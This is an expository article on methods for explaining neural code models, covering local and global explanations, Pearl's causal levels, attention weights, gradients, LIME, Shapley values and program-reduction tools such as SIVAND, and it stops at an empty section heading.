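# Explaining Neural Code Models: Local, Global and Causal Explanations

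## Neural code models, local and global explanations, and what counts as causal

A neural code model is a neural network, trained on source code, that assigns probabilities to small pieces of text called tokens. The main kind is language models for code, which programmers use in tools that complete a line, write a test or repair a bug. In *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) trace these models back to n-gram models, which predict a token from the few tokens immediately before it.

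Explaining a neural code model means giving an account, in terms a person can follow, of why it produces the output it does. Accuracy scores don't provide this. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may complete code correctly by following a pattern that happens to hold in the test set but fails elsewhere, and that accuracy alone cannot reveal this. Researchers have therefore turned to other evidence, some of it correlational and some causal. Whether the causal evidence is more reliable depends a good deal on what "causal" means, and researchers in this field use the word in several ways.

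### From code to probabilities

Before a model can process a program, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are fragments: the method call `readFile()` may become `read`, `File` and some punctuation. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) for the token at position t. To generate code, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. (Models of the BERT type work a little differently, filling a masked gap from the text on both sides.)

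Researchers mostly run the model on existing code and record the next-token probability, which is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, even if it ranked another token higher.

Cross-entropy summarises these probabilities over a whole snippet. It is the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the token's probability. If the model gives the three tokens `return`, `count` and `;` probabilities of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/2, the surprises are 1, 4 and 1 bits, and the cross-entropy is 2 bits. Lower is better, and a model that was certain of every true token would score zero. The variable name accounts for four of the six bits, which is typical of code, where names are harder to guess than punctuation.

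Palacio and colleagues define cross-entropy as a sum over the tokens, without dividing by the number of tokens. By this definition the snippet scores 6, and a function twice as long will tend to score about twice as high even if the model handles it equally well. A difference in scores between two collections of code may therefore only mean that one contains longer functions.

### One prediction, or many

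Suppose a model is completing a Python function and writes `else`. A local explanation accounts for why it wrote `else` at that point. In such a case, Khati and colleagues look for a rationale, a small set of input tokens that is enough to preserve the prediction. For one `else`, their method returned `if`, which any programmer would expect, but also `self`, `context`, an equals sign and a line break.

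A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a corpus, such as whether it generally uses conditions when it completes code. Finding that the model relied on an `if` to predict one `else` does not establish this. Khati and colleagues give "consistently understands conditional logic" as an example of a claim about a model that a developer cannot falsify from single predictions. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for language models in general, between how a model makes a prediction for a specific input and how it works overall.

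Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Some use "local" for the explanation of a single token, while *Protocode* (2025) applies it to a whole generated snippet, broken down by syntax. The meaning of "global" also varies. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts local explanation with the study of a model's inner workings, and describes an earlier survey that puts "global" and "mechanistic" under one heading. Those two terms are better kept separate, because a researcher can trace a model's inner workings on a single prompt as well as on a thousand.

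Moving from one prediction to many also requires a different unit of analysis, because a count of how often the fragment `File` mattered means little to a reader. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023) notes that the tokens a model predicts do not inherently match concepts a person understands. Researchers usually address this by grouping tokens into syntax categories, such as loops, operators or identifiers, using the tree that a parser builds from the code. In the scheme that *Protocode* adopts, for example, the keyword `if` and the whole `if` statement both fall under "Decisions".

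The corpus behind a global explanation is usually a sample of thousands of separate functions from many projects, and seldom a single project's repository. Palacio and colleagues trained most of their models on Java methods from CodeSearchNet, a GitHub collection, and made every input 300 tokens long. Khati and colleagues mined 50,000 Python snippets, built four sets of 100 prompts from them and sampled each prompt 30 times, which gives 12,000 generated sequences from only 400 prompts. Functions taken out of their projects are separated from the other files they depended on, so a pattern found in such a sample may not hold in a particular company's repository, with its own libraries and naming habits.

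Most of the models this literature explains are small and open, such as the two that Khati and colleagues studied, which have 110 million and 400 million parameters. Closed models, meanwhile, write much of the code at large laboratories. They wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive put the share of new code there at three quarters, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

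### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually uses, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a programmer will accept that the model wrote `else` because an `if` block came before it, but the model may have relied on the indentation instead.

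Khati and colleagues measured the second. They showed 37 participants examples of model output, asked them to mark the tokens responsible for it, and compared the answers with the rationales from their own method using Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either). The similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation.

Such a low figure is compatible with perfectly faithful rationales and a model that works quite unlike a programmer, which is how Khati and colleagues read it. It is equally compatible with rationales that are mostly noise. They rule out noise by calling their rationales faithful "by design", because the search selects tokens that preserve the prediction. That argument seems insufficient. Several different subsets of a prompt may each be enough to preserve a prediction of `else`, and finding one of them does not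 establish that the model relied on it when it had the full text.

The opposite failure, a convincing but false explanation, is a particular risk when explanations are written in prose. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) warns that rationalisations produced after a prediction can be false. Atakishiyev and colleagues raise the same doubt about chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out, because it remains unclear whether the output follows from that reasoning.

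Surveys of developers can measure plausibility, but there is no ground truth for faithfulness because nobody knows beforehand what the model used. The natural test is to change something the explanation names and see whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies, which is a causal question.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The standard vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels.

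The level of association concerns how seeing X should change one's belief about Y, written P(y | x). For example, sales records are enough to establish that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens to Y when somebody sets X to a chosen value, written P(y | do(x)), such as what happens to sales if a shop doubles its price. Old records from times of high prices cannot settle this alone, because prices rose then for reasons that may also have affected demand. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened under an alternative, given what did happen. An example is whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took. Even a controlled trial cannot settle this, because nobody can give the same patient the same headache again and withhold the pill. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information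 from that level or a higher one.

To illustrate the levels for code, Palacio and colleagues imagine a researcher who notices that a model predicts less accurately when its input contains bugs, which is an association. The bugs may cause the drop in accuracy, or the length of the input may be a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome: longer functions tend to contain more bugs and may also be harder to predict. The interventional question is how much accuracy would change, on average, if one could remove the bugs and change nothing else. The counterfactual question is whether the model, having written the wrong token for a particular function, would have written the right one without the bug.

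Scope and level are separate ideas, but they tend to go together. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) explains that interventions usually concern a population and counterfactuals an individual case. Most global causal claims are therefore interventional, while a local question such as "why did it write `else` here?" is counterfactual. An average effect can hide individual effects. If removing the condition lowers the probability of `else` by 0.2 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.2 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the probability changes on every prompt.

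Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that research on model internals habitually mixes levels of causal claim, reporting associations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals. Work on code also mixes levels. Palacio and colleagues say that do_code, their method for estimating causal effects from collections of code, asks why a model makes a given prediction, and they call their treatments "counterfactual interventions". Yet they place the analysis on the first two levels of Pearl's scheme, association and intervention, while "why?" belongs to the third, counterfactuals. The average effects that do_code estimates describe a population of programs and do not explain any single completion.

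A neural network is easier to study than Pearl's patient in one respect, because a researcher can rerun it on the same prompt with one token changed and everything else fixed, and observe what it would have done with that exact text. The harder part is defining the change. "Without the condition" could mean deleting the `if` line, replacing it with a comment or restructuring the function, and the model may respond differently to each. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about model internals. They hold that claims about what one prompt would have produced under an intervention nobody ran remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

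### Four things a study can change

Much of the disagreement about causal explanation of code models comes from mixing up studies that change different things.

Some studies treat a property of the programs, such as the presence of bugs or comments, as the supposed cause. Palacio and colleagues compare parallel collections of code, buggy with fixed and commented with uncommented, to ask how the property affects the neural model's predictions. The researcher need not edit any programs, because the method works largely from existing code. It estimates the effect of changing the property with a structural causal model, which is a directed graph with equations that states which variables cause which. Palacio and colleagues argue that experiments would be impractical, because nobody can make developers strip the comments from a training corpus or train hundreds of models to try out treatments.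 "Causal" in such a study means that the estimate is right if the graph is right, and in particular if the graph includes the confounders that matter.

A researcher can intervene on the text of one input by deleting the `if` line and running the model again. Because the researcher made the change and the network stayed the same, there is no confounder. The effect of that edit on that prompt is about as certain as anything in this field, but it is also a very narrow result. The edited text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Zhao and colleagues describe models that keep their high confidence after deletions have reduced the input to nonsense, which makes it hard to say what the original words contributed.

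A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to its output. Researchers can overwrite some of them during the computation, for example by copying in activations from another run (activation patching). Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If overwriting a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, one may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. The same limits apply to a layer that seems to handle conditions in code.

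**How the model was built.** Palacio and colleagues also treat the number of layers, units and attention heads as causes, while noting that these are not changes to the data. Training data is another cause of this kind. To study these causes, researchers have to compare trained models, which are expensive. Comparing one shallow network with one deep one gives a sample of two, even if the researcher runs thousands of functions through them.

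Keeping the four separate resolves some apparent contradictions. One researcher may find that bugs have no average effect on a model's predictions across a corpus, while another flips a prediction by inserting a bug into a single function, and both can be right. Neither result shows which part of the network responds to bugs or how a model trained only on fixed code would behave.

The methods' labels are a poor guide to which ones are causal. do_code is presented as causal inference, though much of its evidence comes from code that nobody altered for the purpose. Attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, is usually considered the correlational alternative, but some attribution methods intervene on the input by deleting tokens one at a time and recording how the output changes.

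## Attention and attribution scores for a single prediction

Studies of code models mostly compute attribution scores from attention weights, gradients, LIME or Shapley values, which can give completely different results for the same prompt. Only attention weights are purely observational. Gradients measure the effect of a very small change to the input, while LIME and Shapley methods remove tokens and run the model again.

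### Attention weights

Most code models are Transformers, networks that pass a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that mixes information between tokens. As Atakishiyev and colleagues set out, the layer first turns each token's vector into three others, called its query, key and value. To update the token `return`, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the length of these vectors, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The new vector for `return` is the average of all the value vectors under these weights:

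Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A weight of 0.6 from `return` to `count` is not enough to conclude that `count` was the most important token, because each layer performs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the heads produce different weights. CodeBERT, a much-studied model of the BERT type, has 12 layers of 12 heads and therefore 144 weights for every pair of tokens. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023) decided against using attention in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* because it is unclear which of the weights matter for a prediction. They note that earlier studies simply averaged over heads and layers. A large weight may also fall on a value vector that later layers hardly use. From the second layer on, the vector at `count` already contains information from other tokens, so a weight on that position is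 not a weight on `count` alone.

Attention weights take part in computing the output, but reading them from a finished run is association in Pearl's causal hierarchy, because the researcher has not changed anything.

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention can serve as an explanation. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. They also found very different attention weights for the same input that barely changed the prediction, and argued that the original weights could not be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in artificial weights for one input is weak evidence about the learned ones.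 They added that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. When they trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, those models' weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model.

The reply makes a good case that learned attention carries information about the task. But it does not establish that a token's attention weight measures its effect on a single prediction, which is how readers will interpret a highlighted line of code. Both papers also mainly tested small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and inferring a token's importance from one of CodeBERT's 144 attention heads seems harder to justify.

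### Attention and the syntax of code

Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, tested whether attention reflects the grammar of code. They ran CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a variant trained with extra information about how values pass between variables, on 5,000 snippets from CodeSearchNet. For each head, they took every pair of tokens with an attention weight above 0.3 and calculated the share that have the same parent in the syntax tree, as `for` and `in` do. They left out heads with fewer than 100 pairs above this threshold. The best of the 144 heads reached 67.25% in CodeBERT and 59% in GraphCodeBERT.

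They also tried to rebuild syntax trees from the model without any training, by splitting the code where the attention patterns of neighbouring tokens differed most. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the best trees scored 45 for CodeBERT and 51 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 26 for a rule that always branches to the right. Attention in these models therefore contains a good deal of information about syntax.

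Attention may contain less than the 67% suggests. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) found that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of all attention values. The remaining values are precise but miss most relations. For example, if a program has 1,000 grammatically related pairs of tokens and a head puts high attention on 40 pairs, 27 of them related, its precision is 67.5% but it has found only 2.7% of the relations. They lowered the threshold to 0.05, which gave the best balance between precision and coverage, and tested models of 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python functions. The best heads covered 30–40% of syntactic relations and about half of the relations between variables that pass values to each other. The missing relations were mostly between syntactic tokens and identifiers, such as `if` and the variable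 it tests.

Anand and colleagues also object that the most precise heads often connect each token to the next one, which is nearly always a grammatical neighbour. This objection may not apply to the 67% figure, because Wan and colleagues say in a footnote that they exclude adjacent tokens. The objection about coverage applies either way.

The phrase "not encoded" also needs some care, because Anand and colleagues took the best single head in each layer, so a relation that several heads represent together could count as missing. Larger and fine-tuned models also covered fewer relations than small ones, even where they did better on benchmarks. Anand and colleagues see the missing relations as a possible reason why code models fail on real projects. But if models improve while this measure falls, either good predictions depend less on syntax than one would expect or the models use syntax in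 a way that doesn't show up in single heads. Neither team changed an input or looked at what the model predicted, so their results concern the information present in attention and cannot explain why a model wrote `else`.

### Gradients and a redundant cue

A gradient measures sensitivity. For each number xⱼ in the input, it is the rate at which the output f(x) changes when xⱼ changes slightly:

sⱼ = ∂f(x) / ∂xⱼ

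A token enters the model as a vector, so the method combines the gradients for all the numbers in that vector into one score. The method takes little compute because one backward pass yields the gradients for every token.

The main weakness of deleting one part of the prompt at a time is that it can miss redundant cues. Suppose a prompt contains two cues that the function should sort a list, one in the docstring (the comment that describes a Python function) and one in the function's name. The model gives the token `sorted` a probability of 0.9 if either cue is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either cue alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both cues score 0, although together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

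The gradient may have the same problem. Let d and n be the strengths of the docstring and name cues, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and suppose the probability is 0.1 + 0.8(d + n − dn), which matches the example whenever each cue is either absent or fully present. The gradient for the docstring is 0.8(1 − n). In the actual prompt both d and n are 1, so this gradient is 0, and by symmetry so is the gradient for the name. The probability has levelled off, so slightly weakening one cue does not change it.

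Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline input x′ with no information in it, such as a blank prompt, and moving in a straight line to the real input x. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, both cues have strength α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The gradient there is 0.8(1 − α), which averages 0.4, so each cue scores 0.4. The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference in the model's output between the prompt and the baseline. Integrated gradients scores add up to this difference in general, a property called completeness.

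The method has its own drawbacks. The scores depend on the baseline, and Zhao and colleagues point out that there is no clear criterion for choosing it. The straight line also passes through points that correspond to no text, because there is no token halfway between a blank and `sort`. Part of each score therefore reflects how the network handles inputs it will never receive.

### LIME and Shapley values

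LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the code model's internals. It makes many variants of the prompt by removing tokens at random, runs the code model on each, and records the output. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one in which each token adds a fixed amount if it is present, and uses these amounts as the scores. LIME normally gives more weight to variants that resemble the original prompt, because the scores are meant to describe the code model's behaviour near that prompt.

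The sort example has only four variants. If LIME weights them equally, the best linear fit gives each cue a score of 0.4, but it also predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the original prompt. As LIME gives less weight to the variant with neither cue, both scores fall towards 0. The scores therefore depend on the weighting, which few readers of a heatmap will know about.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt one by one and crediting each with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the formula as

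φᵢ = Σ_T [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n · C(n − 1, |T|)]

Here n is the number of tokens, the sum runs over every subset T that leaves out token i, and C(n − 1, |T|) is how many of those subsets have the same size as T. The function g(T) is the output with only the tokens in T present, minus the output with no tokens present.

The two cues can be added in either order. The docstring raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 if it is added first, and leaves it unchanged if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4. The name's Shapley value is also 0.4.

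That looks like a better answer than 0 and 0, but the docstring also averages 0.4 if the model needs both cues and gives `sorted` a probability of 0.1 unless both are present. In that case, adding the docstring first leaves the probability unchanged, and adding it second raises it by 0.8.

| Method | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one cue at a time | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
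| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| LIME, all variants weighted equally | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

(The gradients in the right-hand column assume a probability of 0.1 + 0.8dn.) A developer who wants to know whether renaming the function is safe needs to tell the two cases apart, which Shapley values alone can't do. Deletion scores can, but they would lead the developer to dismiss both cues in the first case. Reporting both kinds of score would help, and it takes little extra computation because a Shapley calculation that covers every subset already includes the single deletions.

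Every number in the table except the gradients and integrated gradients comes from removing something from the prompt and observing the result. LIME and Shapley values summarise many such removals in a single score, which loses much of the information about individual removals.

### What it means to remove a token

In the example, a cue was either present or absent. A real model still needs some input in place of a missing feature, so someone has to choose what to use. Janzing and colleagues compare two approaches, both of which average the model's output over possible values of the missing features. The marginal approach draws these values from the data as a whole, regardless of the remaining features. The conditional approach draws only values that tend to occur together with the remaining features.

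The difference matters when features are correlated. In an example adapted from Janzing and colleagues, a model outputs 1 if a function's docstring mentions sorting and 0 otherwise, and it ignores the function's name. Half of the functions in the corpus sort, and name and docstring always agree. For a sorting function, the conditional approach starts from an average output of 0.5. Once the name is known, every matching docstring mentions sorting, so the average rises to 1. The name therefore contributes 0.5 if it is added before the docstring and 0 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25, even though the model never uses it. The marginal approach draws docstrings regardless of the name, so it correctly gives the name a value of 0.

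Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal approach is right because a program's inputs cause its output, and setting one input leaves the others unchanged. Averaging without conditioning therefore gives the effect of an intervention, Pearl's do(x), while conditioning gives an association. They think the original theory behind SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, was wrong to call for conditional averages, and that the marginal averages the software used as an approximation were correct.

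They support this with simulations on linear functions, where they take a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The marginal method came closer to this standard, but the choice of standard guaranteed that result, because the marginal Shapley value of a linear function equals that quantity exactly. The case therefore depends on the argument from causality, which is strong if the aim is faithfulness.

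Marginal draws have the drawback of creating programs nobody would write, such as a function called `sort_items` with a docstring about closing a file. Conditional draws stay realistic but assign importance to features the model ignores. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, where setting one feature also changes the features it influences, according to an assumed causal structure. This would suit a question about programmers, who might write a different docstring if they had chosen a different name. The influence of names on docstrings is irrelevant when the question is what the model does with a given text.

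Methods for text often avoid the choice by deleting the token or replacing it with a blank. This can be worse for code because it can break the syntax. For example, removing `item` and the colon from `for item in items:` leaves `for in items`. A Shapley method will run the model on thousands of fragments like this, many with half of their tokens missing. The effects it measures are real, but they come largely from broken code, and a model's reaction to broken code may have little to do with how it completes a working program.

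### The cost, and a cheaper approximation

An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of tokens. For 500 tokens there are 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 151 digits. Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP software, can estimate them from a sample of subsets. By default it uses about 2p + 2,048 model calls for p features, or 3,048 for a prompt of 500 tokens. If it replaces the removed tokens with several alternatives and averages the results, the number of calls is multiplied by the number of alternatives. Deleting one token at a time would take 501 calls, and attention weights require no calls beyond the prediction itself.

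In a study of eight language models that repaired, reviewed, translated or generated code, Liu and colleagues used GradientExplainer, a method from the same software that needs less computation. It approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients over randomly sampled baselines. Because it needs gradients, it cannot explain a closed model, although Liu and colleagues describe SHAP as treating the model as a black box. In one example, a model rewriting a Java method was about to produce the name `setTitle`. The highest scores went to `setTitle` and `title` in the original code and to `void` in the code the model had already written.

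Liu and colleagues conclude from such scores that the models recognise grammar and structure but overlook critical tokens and cope badly with small changes to the input. A heatmap of the scores may look the same whether a model has recalled a memorised answer or worked it out, because recall also depends on the input tokens. That calls for caution with this study's scores, since in six of the code-review datasets, more than 20% of the test inputs also appeared in the training data. When Liu and colleagues removed test cases that closely resembled training examples, CodeT5+'s accuracy on C#-to-Java translation fell from 70.6% to 53.1%.

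The number of scores is also a problem. Each generated token has a score for every input token and every token generated before it, so an input of 100 tokens and an output of 50 produce 6,225 scores, too many for a developer to read.

### Scoring meaningful parts of a prompt

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, respond to this with FeatureSHAP, which scores parts of a prompt that a programmer would recognise. If the prompt is an English instruction, a language model splits it into segments such as the main task, a special case or the required output. If it is code, a parser separates the function's signature from its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP then removes combinations of parts, runs the model on what is left, and measures how similar each new output is to the original. It computes each part's Shapley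 value from these similarities.

Grouping tokens reduces the computation considerably, since a prompt of 200 tokens may have only eight parts, which allow 256 combinations. The method uses only the model's output, so it also works for closed models. Removing a whole statement disrupts the grammar less than removing scattered tokens, though it can still leave a variable undefined.

To test the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted a part that should not matter into a prompt and checked whether its score was close to 0. In one version, the part was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. In a harder version, it came from another prompt in the same benchmark. They kept only the cases in which the insertion did not change the model's output.

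The scores for a whole prompt sum to 1. FeatureSHAP gave the nonsensical sentences average scores of 0.010 to 0.049, depending on the task and model, while random scoring gave them 0.161 to 0.194. For borrowed parts, Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to assign scores just by reading the prompt and the output. FeatureSHAP's average was lower in five of eight comparisons, and GPT-5-mini's was lower in the other three. In every setting, at least half of FeatureSHAP's scores for inserted parts were exactly 0.

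This is useful evidence that the method does not spread credit at random, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. The filter keeps only the cases where removing the inserted part from the full prompt changes nothing. Deleting one part at a time would therefore score 0 on every case and beat FeatureSHAP, even though that method also gives both sort cues a score of 0. The test only detects credit given to irrelevant parts, so a method can pass it while overlooking important ones. A score above 0 is also not necessarily a mistake. A borrowed instruction to sort a list may change nothing while the original instruction is present but determine the output when that instruction is missing, and a Shapley value should count both situations.

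The filter also leaves an unrepresentative sample, because it keeps prompts on which the model was unusually steady. For GPT-4.1-nano, only 127 of the benchmark's 1,140 programming tasks passed the filter with nonsensical sentences, and 54 with borrowed parts.

It is also unclear how many combinations the published scores are based on. Vitale and colleagues describe the calculation in these tests as exact and exclude prompts with more than 12 parts to keep it feasible, but they also report a sampling ratio of 0, which by their definition would mean sampling none of the combinations. This affects how to interpret the scores. In one of their examples, a model summarised a function that creates a computing instance and waits for the operation to finish. The signature received 45.53% of the credit, and the line that stores the operation's name received 0.00%. That line probably had no influence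 on the summary if the score covers all combinations. But if the score is based on single deletions, the summary may have stayed the same only because the next line also refers to the operation.

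## Deleting and rewriting code to explain a single prediction

LIME and Shapley methods delete parts of an input to compute scores. Other methods present an edited program as the explanation. Some delete code to leave a short fragment that still produces the same prediction, and others look for a small rewrite that changes the prediction. Either result is a causal fact about one input, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on the edited code.

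### Deleting whatever the prediction can do without

Programmers have long used delta debugging to shorten an input that crashes a program. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) adapts this technique to code models. Its tool, SIVAND, shortens a program for as long as the model's prediction stays the same.

SIVAND cuts the program in half and runs the model on each half alone. If one half gives the original prediction, SIVAND discards the other and repeats the process on the half it kept. If neither does, it cuts the program into smaller pieces, tries each piece alone, and then tries the program with each piece missing. It keeps any shorter version that preserves the prediction, and stops when it cannot delete another token.

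Suppose a prediction depends only on the third and sixth of a program's eight tokens. Neither half alone is enough to keep the prediction, so SIVAND divides the program into four pairs. No single pair is enough either, but the prediction stays the same when SIVAND removes the first pair and then the last. SIVAND then removes the fourth and fifth tokens one at a time, which leaves the third and sixth.

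The result is 1-minimal, which means that deleting any single remaining token changes the prediction, though deleting two at once might not. *SkillReducer* (2026), which applies the same algorithm to instructions for AI agents, describes a stronger guarantee that no smaller selection from the remaining pieces would work. This guarantee holds only if adding material to a working fragment never breaks it, and that condition often fails for code models.

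In one example, Code2Vec, a model that names a Java method from its body, predicted `onCreate`. The body called `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState)` and then `setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails)`. An Android developer might explain the name by either call, or by the word `super`. By deleting single characters, SIVAND reduced the body to `s.onCreate();` without changing the prediction. The model's probability for the name fell from 1.0 to 0.46 during the reduction and ended at 0.79, which SIVAND allows because it only checks whether the name is still the top prediction.

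So Code2Vec can name this method without `setContentView`, but it may still have used that call in the full method, where the call might also have been enough to predict the name.

Rabin and colleagues tested two models that name Java methods, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, and two that look for a wrongly used variable in Python, a recurrent network (RNN) and a Transformer. For correct predictions, SIVAND deleted on average 62% and 61% of the removable tokens for the naming models, and 94% and 89% for the other two. The last two figures exclude the variables, which SIVAND had to keep because they are the possible answers. Inputs with wrong predictions were about as easy to reduce as those with correct ones, so a short fragment does not show that the prediction is correct.

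The tokens that SIVAND kept overlapped with those receiving the most attention by 64% for Code2Vec and 86% for the Transformer. For Code2Vec, a random selection of the same size would overlap by at least 38%.

A prediction can have several minimal fragments, and the unit of deletion affects which one SIVAND finds. For example, Code2Vec correctly named one method `main`. Deleting whole nodes of the syntax tree left `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests that the signature was responsible. Deleting characters left a fragment with the identifier `Main` in its body. Both fragments preserve the prediction, so a developer who sees only one gets an incomplete explanation.

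Many fragments are also invalid code. Code2Vec only accepts code that parses, and only 37 of about 351 candidates per method parsed. The variable-misuse models accept any sequence of tokens, so SIVAND could reduce their inputs to strings that Python can't run. A later version in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) uses the grammar to generate only valid programs. This avoids wasted attempts, but a valid function of five tokens is still unlike anything a programmer would write.

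SIVAND is slow for large collections of code. With Code2Vec, it took an average of 106 seconds per method, or about 295 hours for 10,000 methods. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) similarly reports "hundreds of hours" for SIVAND. But like FeatureSHAP, SIVAND works for closed models.

### Whether the remaining code still contains the bug

A vulnerability detector may flag a function because of its security bug, or because of something that happens to accompany bugs in the training data. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used delta debugging to tell these apart. They took the vulnerable functions that a model had correctly flagged, shortened each one for as long as the model still flagged it, and checked whether the bug was still there. They kept only fragments that compiled and had no new bugs. They checked for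 the original bug mainly with Infer, a tool that looks for bugs without running the code.

A model flagged a function that copied 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. It still flagged the function after the line that did the copying was deleted, even though the function was then harmless.

Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags. Suneja and colleagues define signal-aware recall as the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags and whose shortened versions still contain the bug. They compared the two measures for a convolutional network (CNN), an RNN and a graph network (GNN) on two synthetic datasets, s-bAbI and Juliet, and a third drawn from GitHub projects.

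| Dataset | CNN: recall → signal-aware recall | RNN | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4% → 58.4% | 95.9% → 59.6% | 99.7% → 62.7% |
| Juliet | 99.9% → 77.0% | 98.6% → 76.0% | 99.9% → 76.8% |
| GitHub | 54.9% → 46.2% | 61.8% → 52.4% | 69.8% → 60.8% |

On s-bAbI, more than a third of the correct detections remained after the bug was removed. The smaller drop on GitHub code is less reassuring than it looks, because accuracy there was only 57–60%. The functions behind 13% of the CNN's correct detections also could not be shortened, because the shortened versions did not compile. These functions still contained their bugs, so they presumably counted in the model's favour.

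Suneja and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because an even shorter fragment might lack the bug. But the measure can also be too low. Suppose a model flags any function that has either an overflowing write or an unusual array declaration. Delta debugging will keep one of the two. If it keeps the declaration, the function counts against the model, even though the model would have flagged the write alone. So when the shortened function lacks the bug, this shows that the model raises a false alarm on that function, which is a real defect, but not that it failed to recognise the bug in the original.

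In a follow-up, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) expanded the training data with shortened programs that still contain the bug, among other changes, and improved signal awareness by up to 4.8 times. Some of the gain may come from the added programs' resemblance to the test fragments.

### Enough to keep a prediction, or enough to change it

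The same problem arises with the redundant sorting cues in the docstring and the function's name. Delta debugging would delete one cue and keep the other, because one is enough to preserve the prediction. A developer who then deleted only the surviving cue from the full prompt would see no change, because the prediction changes only when both cues are deleted.

Finding the smallest part of an input that is enough for a prediction is a separate search from finding the smallest part whose removal destroys the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) traces this distinction to Dabkowski and Gal's work on images. The rationales of Khati and colleagues, like SIVAND's fragments, come only from the first search.

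*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives stricter, formal definitions of both terms. A feature is redundant only if no minimal sufficient set contains it. By this definition, neither sorting cue is redundant, although neither is necessary. A set of features is sufficient only if the prediction holds for every possible value of the other features, whereas SIVAND tests one alternative, in which the rest of the program is missing. `s.onCreate();` is enough alone, but Code2Vec might give a different name to a long method that contains the same call.

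### Rewriting code until the prediction changes

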